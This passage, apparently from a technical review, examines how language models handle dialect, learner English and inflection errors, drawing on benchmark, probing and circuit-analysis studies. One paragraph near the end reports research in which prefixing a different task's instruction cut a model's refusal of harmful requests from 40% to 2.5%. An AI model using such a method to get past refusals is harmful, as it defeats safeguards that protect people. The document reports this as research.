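In the dialects, these forms are regular grammar, not errors. Speakers of African American English can say "She always studying" without *is*, but they can't drop the *is* at the end of "I know where she is". An uninflected *be* describes something that happens regularly, as in "I be over with my friends", from an interview that Tan and colleagues quote. Learners' forms are less stable because they change with proficiency. They also depend on the learner's first language. For example, speakers of Russian or Japanese, which have no articles, often omit *a* and *the*.

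Speakers omit particular words in particular places, usually where a listener can supply them. The artificial edits do not follow such patterns, so they only loosely resemble the writing of learners and dialect speakers.

### Perplexity on interviews and forum posts

In *Mind Your Inflections!*, Tan and colleagues also tested whether BITE, their encoding that separates lemmas from endings, helps BERT with dialects. They trained one BERT with BITE and one without it on Wikipedia and books. They then calculated each model's pseudo-perplexity on about 50,000 lines from interviews with African Americans born between 1891 and 2005, and on 2.2 million lines from a Singaporean computer forum. To do this, they hid some of the words in the lines. Pseudo-perplexity is lower when the model gives the hidden words a higher probability.

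The paper states that BITE lowered pseudo-perplexity to between 50 and 65% of the standard model's value. Its appendix gives these figures:

| Text | Ordinary encoding | Lemmas only | BITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore forum | 92.58 | 85.43 | 52.67 |
| African American interviews | 13.92 | 13.27 | 9.84 |
| Standard English | 7.72 | 7.87 | 7.92 |

By these figures, pseudo-perplexity fell to 57% of its original value for the forum but only to 71% for the interviews. Most of the fall comes from how the average is calculated. Pseudo-perplexity is an average per word, and BITE's inflection symbols count as extra words, which makes the interviews 15% longer. Before averaging, the totals for the two encodings differ by less than 1% on both dialects. Dividing the interview total by the original number of words would give BITE a score of 14.0, no better than the ordinary encoding. Tan and colleagues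 rejected that calculation because it penalises BITE for having more symbols to predict.

Reducing words to their lemmas allows a cleaner comparison because it leaves the word count unchanged. It lowered pseudo-perplexity by 8% on the forum and 5% on the interviews, which suggests that unfamiliar endings cause only a small part of BERT's difficulty with these texts. The forum also contains computer jargon and Singaporean particles such as *lah* and *lor*.

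Tan and colleagues used pseudo-perplexity because there were few task datasets in these dialects. Pseudo-perplexity is only a proxy for task performance, because a model can give "She always studying" a low probability and still answer correctly when asked who is studying.

### Dialect grammar added by rule

To measure task performance, researchers need dialect text with known correct answers. One way to get it is to rewrite existing test questions automatically. *VALUE* (2022) did this with 11 grammar rules for African American English. Its successor, *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022), has 189 rules covering 50 dialects. The rules come from an atlas in which linguists recorded how common each feature is in each variety of English. The program applies a dialect's obligatory features every time, rare ones 30% of the time, and those in between 60% of the time. It doesn't change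 vocabulary, so any loss of accuracy comes from grammar.

Ziems and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa on CoQA, a set of conversations in which each question about a passage can depend on earlier ones. They rewrote only the questions. The table shows F1 for models trained on standard text.

| Dialect of the questions | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 77.2 | 81.8 |
| Chicano English | 76.6 | 81.5 |
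| Appalachian English | 74.4 | 79.1 |
| African American English | 71.2 | 76.6 |
| Indian English | 70.8 | 76.1 |
| Colloquial Singapore English | 61.5 | 68.8 |

The largest relative drop is 20%, for BERT on Singapore English. Ziems and colleagues report it as 25% because they divide by the lower score. From a sample of errors, they suspected that the two main causes were omitted prepositions and the use of *one* after a relative clause in place of *that* or *who*, neither of which is a change of inflection. Training RoBERTa on questions rewritten in the same dialect raised its score on dialect questions from 68.8 to 80.2 and lowered its score on standard questions by only 0.3 points.

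Native speakers checked 92 of the rules and accepted more than 80% of each rule's edits. When speakers of Indian English corrected the rewritten questions, BERT's score rose from 70.8 to 72.3, so the drop measured on the uncorrected questions was slightly too large. These speakers were correcting a program's sentences, so the test doesn't show how they would have phrased the questions themselves.

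In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) applied the same program to questions for three language models. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions that people typed into Google. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Model | BoolQ: standard | African American | Singapore | MMLU: standard | African American | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
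| Gemma 2B | 71.3 | 67.8 | 66.5 | 34.1 | 34.2 | 34.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.4 | 82.7 | 79.8 | 61.3 | 59.7 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.7 | 85.9 | 84.6 | 71.5 | 69.7 | 68.7 |

The paper's abstract reports a much larger reduction, of up to 20%. This figure counts only questions the model answered correctly in standard English, so a changed answer can lower the score but never raise it. On MMLU, Gemma lost 16 points by this measure, although its overall accuracy was almost the same in African American English as in standard English. Gemma was guessing at many of the questions, and rewording them changed some of its guesses.

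Pan and colleagues also applied each rule separately, so inflection and omission can be compared. The table shows five of the rules that reliably lowered accuracy, with the average change in percentage points on the questions where each rule applied.

| Rule | Questions | Change |
|---|---|---|
| *It* for *there*, as in "is it a difference between…" | 1,629 | −3.11 |
| Omitted prepositions | 28,036 | −1.22 |
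| Omitted *be* before a noun phrase | 5,911 | −0.96 |
| Omitted *a* or *an* | 9,671 | −0.33 |
| Unmarked plurals | 16,804 | −0.27 |

Unmarked plurals hardly mattered. Omitting *be* did over three times as much damage per question as leaving plurals unmarked, while omitting *the* rarely lowered accuracy. The most harmful rule replaces a word. These are averages, and a single omission can still cause an error. When *is* was omitted from "Which fraction is greater than 2 over 5?", GPT-4o-mini changed its answer from the correct 5/10 to 4/10, which equals 2/5.

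Several features together can lower accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. On 4,452 questions, omitting prepositions lowered accuracy by 0.5 points, omitting *be* by 0.3 and using the Singaporean *one* by 0.4. All three together lowered it by 2.0 points.

### Prompts rewritten by speakers

For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024), Lin, Mao and colleagues hired 13 speakers of African American English to rewrite 1,216 problems in programming, mathematics, logic and planning, because rules cannot reproduce a speaker's choice of words. A second speaker checked that each version sounded natural, and people who did not speak the dialect checked that it kept the essential information. The table shows the percentage of problems that some of the models solved.

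| Model | Standard English | African American English |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 89.2 | 86.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 81.0 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 71.6 |
| GPT-4o, told to reason step by step | 82.6 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.3 | 59.9 |

About four fifths of GPT-4o's drop in performance came from the planning problems, which ask for the shortest time needed to finish a set of steps. Its success rate on these fell from 78% to 31%, while it fell by 5 points or less on the other types of problem. Telling GPT-4o to reason step by step reduced the drop on planning problems to 10 points, so it may have been more likely to answer immediately when the wording was informal.

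The rewritten prompts differ from the originals in grammar, vocabulary, spelling and tone, so the gap measures the combined effect of all four. Lin and colleagues ran two further tests to separate these effects. They first added typing errors to the standard prompts until the models' perplexity on them matched that on the dialect prompts. The larger models still did better on the misspelled prompts than on the dialect ones, which confirms that perplexity is an unreliable guide to accuracy. They then used rules to add African American grammatical features to the standard prompts. Adding more features lowered scores further, but even the version with the most features lowered them less than the speakers' own text did.

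Lin and colleagues attribute the remainder to conversational habits, such as writing "wrap it up" where the original prompt says to encode the answer. Their direct evidence is modest. GPT-4o's performance correlated at −0.32 with the frequency of words typical of the rewritten prompts, and at −0.26 with the frequency of well-documented dialect features. Some rewritten instructions may also be less explicit than the originals. For example, GPT-4o did not recognise "you gon' write a python function, python_function" as an instruction about the function's name.

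Two studies from 2026 test whether models can recognise and write dialect, but not how accurately they perform tasks in it. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, 2026) used 100 excerpts from the same interview collection as Tan and colleagues. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning identified dialect features very well (F1 of 0.91), but used fewer of them than the speakers did when it continued the conversations. *DialectLLM* (2026) found that even Claude Opus 4.1 had trouble telling which variety of English a user was writing. The paper's conclusion that such a model cannot reliably understand the user's request does not follow, since people often understand a speaker whose accent or dialect they cannot name.

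### Simulated learner English

The largest reported losses are for learner English, but these figures are the least reliable. In *Trans-EnV*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) took typical errors from essays by learners from ten first-language backgrounds. They had one language model add these errors to test questions and another check that the meaning had survived. They also simulated 18 dialects. Across seven models, the dialects lowered accuracy by an average of 1.3% on knowledge tests and 4.7% on reasoning tests, while learner English lowered it by 10.9% and 22.6%.

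The learner versions also replace difficult words and remove advanced grammar, so these losses cannot be attributed to changed endings and missing words alone. Many questions may have become unanswerable. In one arithmetic problem, "twice as many cars as Robert" became "twice many car Robert". Human judges found that only 84% of the edits that passed the automatic check preserved the meaning. If errors were independent, about 70% of questions would keep their meaning after two such edits.

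The scores fit this explanation. On the arithmetic test GSM8K, six models solved 91 to 96% of the original problems and 75 to 77% of the versions in elementary learner English. Models of different ability are unlikely to score so similarly unless many of the problems have lost information. On WinoGrande, which offers two answers per question, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 91% to 45%. A model that didn't understand the text would still get about 50% by guessing, so a lower score suggests that the questions or the scoring were faulty.

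### What a charge of discrimination needs

Tan and colleagues conclude from their attack that models trained on SQuAD 2.0 "will inadvertently discriminate against L2 speakers" (second-language speakers) if companies deploy them as they are. This conclusion is too strong because, as they acknowledge, the attack does not search for the errors that speakers make. A worst-case score shows that a harmful combination of endings exists, but not that the system serves some groups of people less well than others, which is what discrimination means. Searched attacks also succeed on standard English, as the synonym swaps did, so a model's vulnerability to them does not show that it treats one group worse.

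Tan and colleagues cite a man whom police arrested after Facebook mistranslated his "good morning" as "attack them". The case shows how much harm a mistranslation can do, but it is not evidence about English inflections, because the man wrote in Arabic.

Supporting a claim that a model discriminates against a group requires text that represents what the group writes, including how often each form occurs, because frequency can matter as much as severity. In Pan and colleagues' tests, using *it* for *there* did about eleven times as much harm per question as leaving plurals unmarked, but unmarked plurals affected ten times as many questions, so the total losses were similar. These totals assume that speakers use each form wherever they can. People vary, though, and many stay closer to standard English when they write on a computer than when they talk to friends.

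Supporting the claim also requires a standard version of each text with the same correct answer, and evidence that readers who know the dialect can find that answer. Otherwise the rewriting may have caused the drop in performance, as it probably did in much of the simulated learner English. Lin and colleagues' prompts come closest to meeting these conditions, and their results support the claim for the models of 2024. The gap persisted even when they told models to rephrase the prompt in standard English before answering. Rephrasing also tended to lengthen replies, so dialect speakers could pay more and still get worse results.

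The evidence that inflection causes much of this gap is weak. MORPHEUS lowered BERT's score on answerable questions by 29%, whereas unmarked plurals lowered the newer models' scores by about a quarter of a percentage point. The models and tasks differ, and only the first figure comes from a search. A search limited to forms recorded in a dialect, and to the places where its speakers use them, would find failures that those speakers could encounter. Tan and colleagues propose modelling the language of learners and dialect speakers directly.

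## What measurements inside the models show about grammar

When a model answers correctly despite a wrong ending or a missing word, it may have processed the sentence as if nothing had changed, or it may have represented the error without using that information. Behavioural tests alone can't distinguish whether a model represents a grammatical property from whether it uses it. A model represents a property if its activations differ systematically between, say, singular and plural subjects. It uses the property for a task if removing that difference would change its answers.

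### Detecting errors from a frozen network

Yin and colleagues tested representation with probes, small classifiers trained to predict a property of a text from the numbers inside a model. For each of their eight error types, they took 10,000 correct sentences and put one or two errors into half of them. They then trained a probe on each layer to tell correct sentences from incorrect ones, without changing the model itself. The probe gives each word a weight, and the researchers counted an error as located if it was at one of the two most heavily weighted positions. The training labels did not include the errors' positions.

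The table shows mean accuracy in per cent over the error types. Guessing would detect 50% of the errors.

| Model | Detection, input embeddings | Detection, best layer | Location, input embeddings | Location, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 65.8 | 84.3 | 18.7 | 63.3 |
| BERT | 64.7 | 87.8 | 48.6 | 79.3 |
| RoBERTa | 66.0 | 90.4 | 53.4 | 80.3 |

Input embeddings represent each piece of text before the network processes its context. The probe itself can combine information from several words, which may explain why it does better than chance even on the embeddings. BERT's layers add a further 23 points. BERT's middle layers were best for detecting errors, but its higher layers located wrong verb forms and agreement errors more accurately. Errors in word order were the hardest to detect.

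BERT thus represents many of the errors that can change its answers. However, these errors were placed randomly, so the probe results don't show how well BERT represents the errors that a search selects as most harmful.

Yin and colleagues' masked-word test needs no trained classifier. They took pairs of sentences from the NUCLE essays, each with a student's version and a correction that differed in one word. They hid one nearby word at a time and compared the probability that BERT gave it in each version. In "the financial burden of these group of people", the wrong determiner lowered the probability of *group* by 0.41, of the preceding *of* by 0.09 and of *burden* by 0.01. In the 2,513 pairs with agreement errors, the largest average drop was for the word just before the verb, which is usually its subject.

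Grammatically linked words are often also neighbours, and the averages group words only by distance, so they can't separate the effect of grammar from that of distance. One example helps to do so. When a student wrote "the nuclear reactor" for "a nuclear reactor", the probability of *reactor*, the noun the article belongs to, fell by 0.42, while that of *nuclear*, the word closer to the article, fell by 0.31. The test shows that BERT uses endings and articles to predict words, but it doesn't show that a fine-tuned BERT uses them to classify reviews.

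### Information that a model represents but doesn't use

The standard objection to probes is that they can find information that the model doesn't use in its decisions. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, demonstrated this with MNLI. They selected about 70,000 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help a model label them. Probes of models trained on these pairs still identified the tense of other sentences with 78 to 83% accuracy, about the same as probes of models trained on an equally large sample of ordinary MNLI pairs.

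Most of this information came from word representations that other researchers had pre-trained. When the networks started with random representations, accuracy on tense fell to between 60 and 63%. The networks were older types, not transformers. The program that selected the pairs also made some mistakes, so a few other tenses probably remained. The general problem remains despite these limitations, because a probe measures only what it can extract.

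Causal methods address the objection by erasing the information and checking whether the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this for BERT:

1. Train a simple classifier to predict a property, such as word class, from BERT's representations.
2. Remove the part of the representations that the classifier relied on.
3. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than always choosing the most common class.
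4. Let BERT predict words from what is left.
5. Compare the result with the effect of removing an equally large random part.

In the main test, BERT could see the word it had to predict and normally got 94% right. Erasing the distinction between 12 word classes lowered this to 62%, while removing information at random lowered it to 90%. A probe could find the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, but erasing that information did not lower BERT's accuracy. Across six properties, probe accuracy was unrelated to how much erasing the property lowered BERT's accuracy.

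*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) found that the erasure itself was too coarse. BERT represents each subword with 768 numbers, and repeating the procedure for grammatical relations, such as subject and object, removed 779 directions, which must have left almost nothing. The paper compared the procedure with two more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between the average for that class and the average for all others. LEACE provably removes everything that a linear classifier could use to identify the class.

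The table shows BERT's accuracy on visible words after erasure, with the result of equally large random removals in brackets.

| Information erased | Original method | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 word classes | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |
| 45 finer classes | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
| Grammatical relations | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |

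In two of the three cases, the original method did less damage than random removal, so its results are not evidence about grammar. The newer methods show that BERT uses grammatical information to predict words, though much less than the original figures suggested. The finer classes, which also distinguish inflections such as singular and plural nouns, mattered most. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues erased information about the 12 word classes, prediction of determiners, conjunctions and pronouns worsened far more than prediction of nouns or verbs, though the sample for each class seems to have been small.

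In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) applied erasure to inflection. BERT had to choose between *goes* and *go* in sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys … to the movies", where the plural *keys* is a distraction. Erasing number from the subject's representation made BERT choose the wrong form more often, but only when done in the first eight layers. Erasing it at the verb's position increased errors only in the last few layers. BERT therefore passes the information from the noun to the verb between these two stages.

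Much of the information about the subject reaches the verb's position indirectly, through other words. Accuracy fell by about 10 points when Lasri and colleagues stopped the verb's position from drawing directly on the subject, and by up to 40 points when they stopped all the other words from doing so.

They used the older, coarser erasure method, but included a useful check. Erasing the pattern that marks number in verbs had little effect when they applied it to the subject noun, and vice versa. BERT evidently encodes number differently in nouns and verbs, and erasure did much damage only when it removed the encoding that matched the word.

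Choosing a verb form requires information about grammatical number, but BERT hardly needed to distinguish endings on MNLI in Tan and colleagues' dummy-symbol test. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) considers two explanations for such indifference to grammar. BERT may lack adequate representations of syntax, or it may have them but never learn from MNLI that they matter for inference. The experiments mostly support the second explanation, called the "missed connection". Adding a small number of training examples based on one construction made BERT more sensitive to syntax in general. The added examples did not help with every construction, so some gaps in BERT's representations probably remain.

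### Network components that process Polish endings

Walkowiak and colleagues looked for the parts of a network that process inflections. They began by comparing TextFooler with three other attacks on classifiers for Polish, Czech and English. WordNetTextFooler also substitutes synonyms, BERT-Attack substitutes words that BERT suggests, and TextBugger mostly garbles letters. The table shows how much each attack reduced accuracy, in percentage points.

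| Task | Language | TextBugger | TextFooler | WordNetTextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | English | 1.9 | 8.4 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| | Polish | 5.1 | 8.5 | 5.1 | 2.0 |
| | Czech | 5.4 | 10.8 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| Sentiment | English | 10.3 | 19.7 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| | Polish | 7.7 | 9.7 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| | Czech | 8.0 | 22.6 | 1.8 | 3.0 |

The paper names TextBugger as the most damaging attack, but by these figures TextFooler did the most damage on all six datasets. The damage does not differ consistently between English and the more inflected Polish and Czech. The datasets are also hard to compare, since the English topic classifier had four categories, the Polish one 34 and the Czech one 37. None of the attacks searches for wrong word endings.

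For the internal analysis, the researchers trained XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, to classify the sentiment of Polish and English reviews. They then built a parallel dataset by replacing one noun per sentence with a synonym. One Polish version uses syncretic synonyms, which have the same form in several cases, like *disco*, and the other uses synonyms with ordinary case endings, like *imprezy* ("parties"). A third version replaces English nouns with English synonyms. Each version has 244 pairs of original and altered sentences.

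Their method, edge attribution patching, treats the network as a graph whose nodes are its components and whose edges are the connections between them. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on an original sentence and on its altered version, and record the signals along every edge.
2. Estimate how much the probability of the correct label would change if one edge carried the signal from the altered sentence. Gradients provide this estimate for all edges at once, so there is no need to test each edge separately.
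3. Average the estimates over the dataset and keep the edges with the largest effects. These form a "circuit".
4. Run the model on the original sentences again, with every edge outside the circuit carrying the altered signal, and check whether the circuit alone still produces the right label.

The circuit for inflected synonyms had five attention heads in the first layer that the circuit for syncretic synonyms lacked. Attention heads are components that determine which words the network combines. The five heads appeared in circuits of several sizes but not in the English circuit, and Walkowiak and colleagues concluded that the heads process inflection. They also found that circuits with these heads withstood attacks better. With 50 edges, the inflected circuit classified 67.5% of the TextFooler examples correctly and the syncretic circuit 55.0%.

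The evidence for both conclusions is limited. Only the 50-edge circuits worked properly. All the larger ones, with 75 to 300 edges, scored 44 to 60% on the original sentences, where guessing would give about 50%. Even with 50 edges, the syncretic circuit was right only 70% of the time before any attack, compared with 89% for the inflected one. The English circuit, which lacks the five heads, scored 66.7% against TextFooler, almost the same as the inflected circuit.

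The dataset also changes the whole noun, not just its ending, so the five heads may respond to something other than the ending. Changing only the case ending of the same noun would be a more direct test. The researchers kept only pairs in which the substitution changed the model's prediction. Each text appears about ten times with different words, so there may be only about 25 distinct texts.

### Pre-training on shuffled sentences

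A more drastic test of whether models need grammar is to withhold it during pre-training. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, pre-trained RoBERTa on books and Wikipedia after shuffling the words in every sentence. They pre-trained another version only on words drawn at random according to their frequency, so it could not learn which words occur together. They then fine-tuned all versions on ordinary sentences. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

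| Test | Normal text | Shuffled sentences | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 86.1 | 82.6 | 71.9 |
| SST-2 | 93.8 | 90.4 | 83.2 |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 94.5 | 89.7 | 58.6 |
| Probe for grammatical links | 87.0 | 79.4 | 80.1 |
| Choice of verb form | 91.2 | 59.0 | 65.4 |

Shuffling lowered accuracy on the classification tasks by an average of only 3.3 points. These tasks included PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words but can differ in meaning because of word order. Sinha and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit of pre-training comes from knowing which words occur together.

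The last two rows support the objection to probes. A trained probe recovered grammatical links about as well from the model that had seen only random words as from the one trained on shuffled sentences, so the probe must have learned much of the task itself. When the models had to choose between singular and plural verbs without a probe, pre-training on shuffled sentences lowered accuracy by 32 points, bringing it close to the 50% expected from guessing.

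The models could still learn word order during fine-tuning. When the researchers also shuffled the fine-tuning data, accuracy on ordinary sentences fell noticeably on most tasks. Their result is therefore about what pre-training needs to provide, not whether word order matters.

Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, found that the shuffling had left some order intact. Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before the tokenizer split them, so the pieces of each word stayed together in order. This taught the model to use positions. A simple classifier could tell from the representations of the model trained on shuffled text which of two words came first in a normal sentence with 65 to 72% accuracy, compared with about 81% for the normal model and 50 to 53% for one with no position information.

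They also tried harder tasks. On six of these, pre-training on shuffled text lowered scores by an average of 8.1 points, compared with 1.75 on two others. One of the six involves working out what a pronoun refers to, as in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". A model needs the word order to identify *he*, because the words alone don't show who explained the theory to whom.

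Word order is often redundant because the words suggest it. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) reports that shuffling the input lowered scores on nearly all GLUE tasks, but that scores fell little or not at all when a language model first put the words back into their most likely order. This reordering fails when the original order was an unlikely one. For example, a model given *chef*, *onion* and *chopped* would probably write that the chef chopped the onion, even if the original sentence said that the onion chopped the chef.

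Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, trained probes to distinguish subjects from objects in ordinary sentences, then applied them to sentences such as "The onion chopped the chef". In BERT's early layers, the representation of a noun mostly reflected its usual role. In later layers, the probes could identify its actual role, even though "The chef chopped the onion" contains the same words. When the researchers moved words by at most two positions, probes did no better than chance on nouns in unusual roles. BERT therefore represents word order in detail, though these probes don't show whether it uses that order in a particular task.

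### Sentence patterns as shortcuts

In the 2026 ablation results, many stable answers came from individual words that predict the label. A sentence's grammatical pattern can also act as a shortcut. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" and also to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of word classes but no meaning. Such a model responds to grammar, but it treats a pattern common in geography questions as a sign that the answer is a country.

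To test this, they fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on 21,606 statements of facts from Wikipedia, using a different sentence pattern for each kind of fact. They then put each of these facts into the pattern for its own subject area or into one for another area. The table shows the percentage of correct completions for two of the models.

| Wording | 7B, own pattern | 7B, other pattern | 13B, own pattern | 13B, other pattern |
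|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 92 | 51 | 94 | 40 |
| Synonyms | 91 | 43 | 93 | 42 |
| Antonyms | 90 | 49 | 93 | 56 |
| Random words of the same classes | 22 | 27 | 13 | 24 |
| Paraphrase | 75 | 63 | 84 | 50 |

Changing the pattern roughly halved accuracy, although the facts stayed the same. Swapping in antonyms, which should have made the statements false, had almost no effect when the pattern was familiar, so the models were also undersensitive to meaning. Random words with the right parts of speech usually broke the association, so the "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" example is not typical of this experiment. Each pattern also had its own set phrases, and the synonym version replaced only some of the words, so familiar wording may explain part of the effect.

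Shaib and colleagues report similar effects in models they did not train. When they replaced words in sentiment instructions with synonyms, GPT-4o scored 69% with familiar patterns and 36% with unfamiliar ones. But they could not see GPT-4o's training data, so they counted a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with the original wording. Instructions that have already failed are likely to fail again after small changes, so some gap would appear even without a grammatical shortcut. The researchers call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, and they did not test reasoning models.

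The researchers also found that putting an instruction from another kind of task before 1,000 harmful requests reduced the share that OLMo 2 7B refused from 40% to 2.5%. When they used synonyms in the same grammatical pattern, the model refused 36%, which suggests that the exact wording mattered much more than the grammar.

### When an edit changes the explanation but not the answer

An edit can also change the apparent reasons for a model's answer without changing the answer. In *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models*, Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues (2022) tested this using Integrated Gradients, which scores how much each word contributed to a prediction. For each of 872 SST-2 sentences, they searched for edits that substantially changed these scores but not RoBERTa's label. Wrong or different inflections succeeded for 39.5% of the sentences, deletions for 32.1%, synonyms for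 67.1% and misspellings for 86.0%.

These rates partly reflect which words the program edited. It misspelled the words with the highest scores but deleted those with the lowest. Deleting just the lowest-scoring word changed the explanation substantially in only 7% of sentences. A changed explanation may mean that RoBERTa reached the same label from different words, or that the scores are unreliable. The second possibility is serious because, for "I am not unhappy", which RoBERTa correctly rated positive, the method counted *not* as evidence against a positive label.
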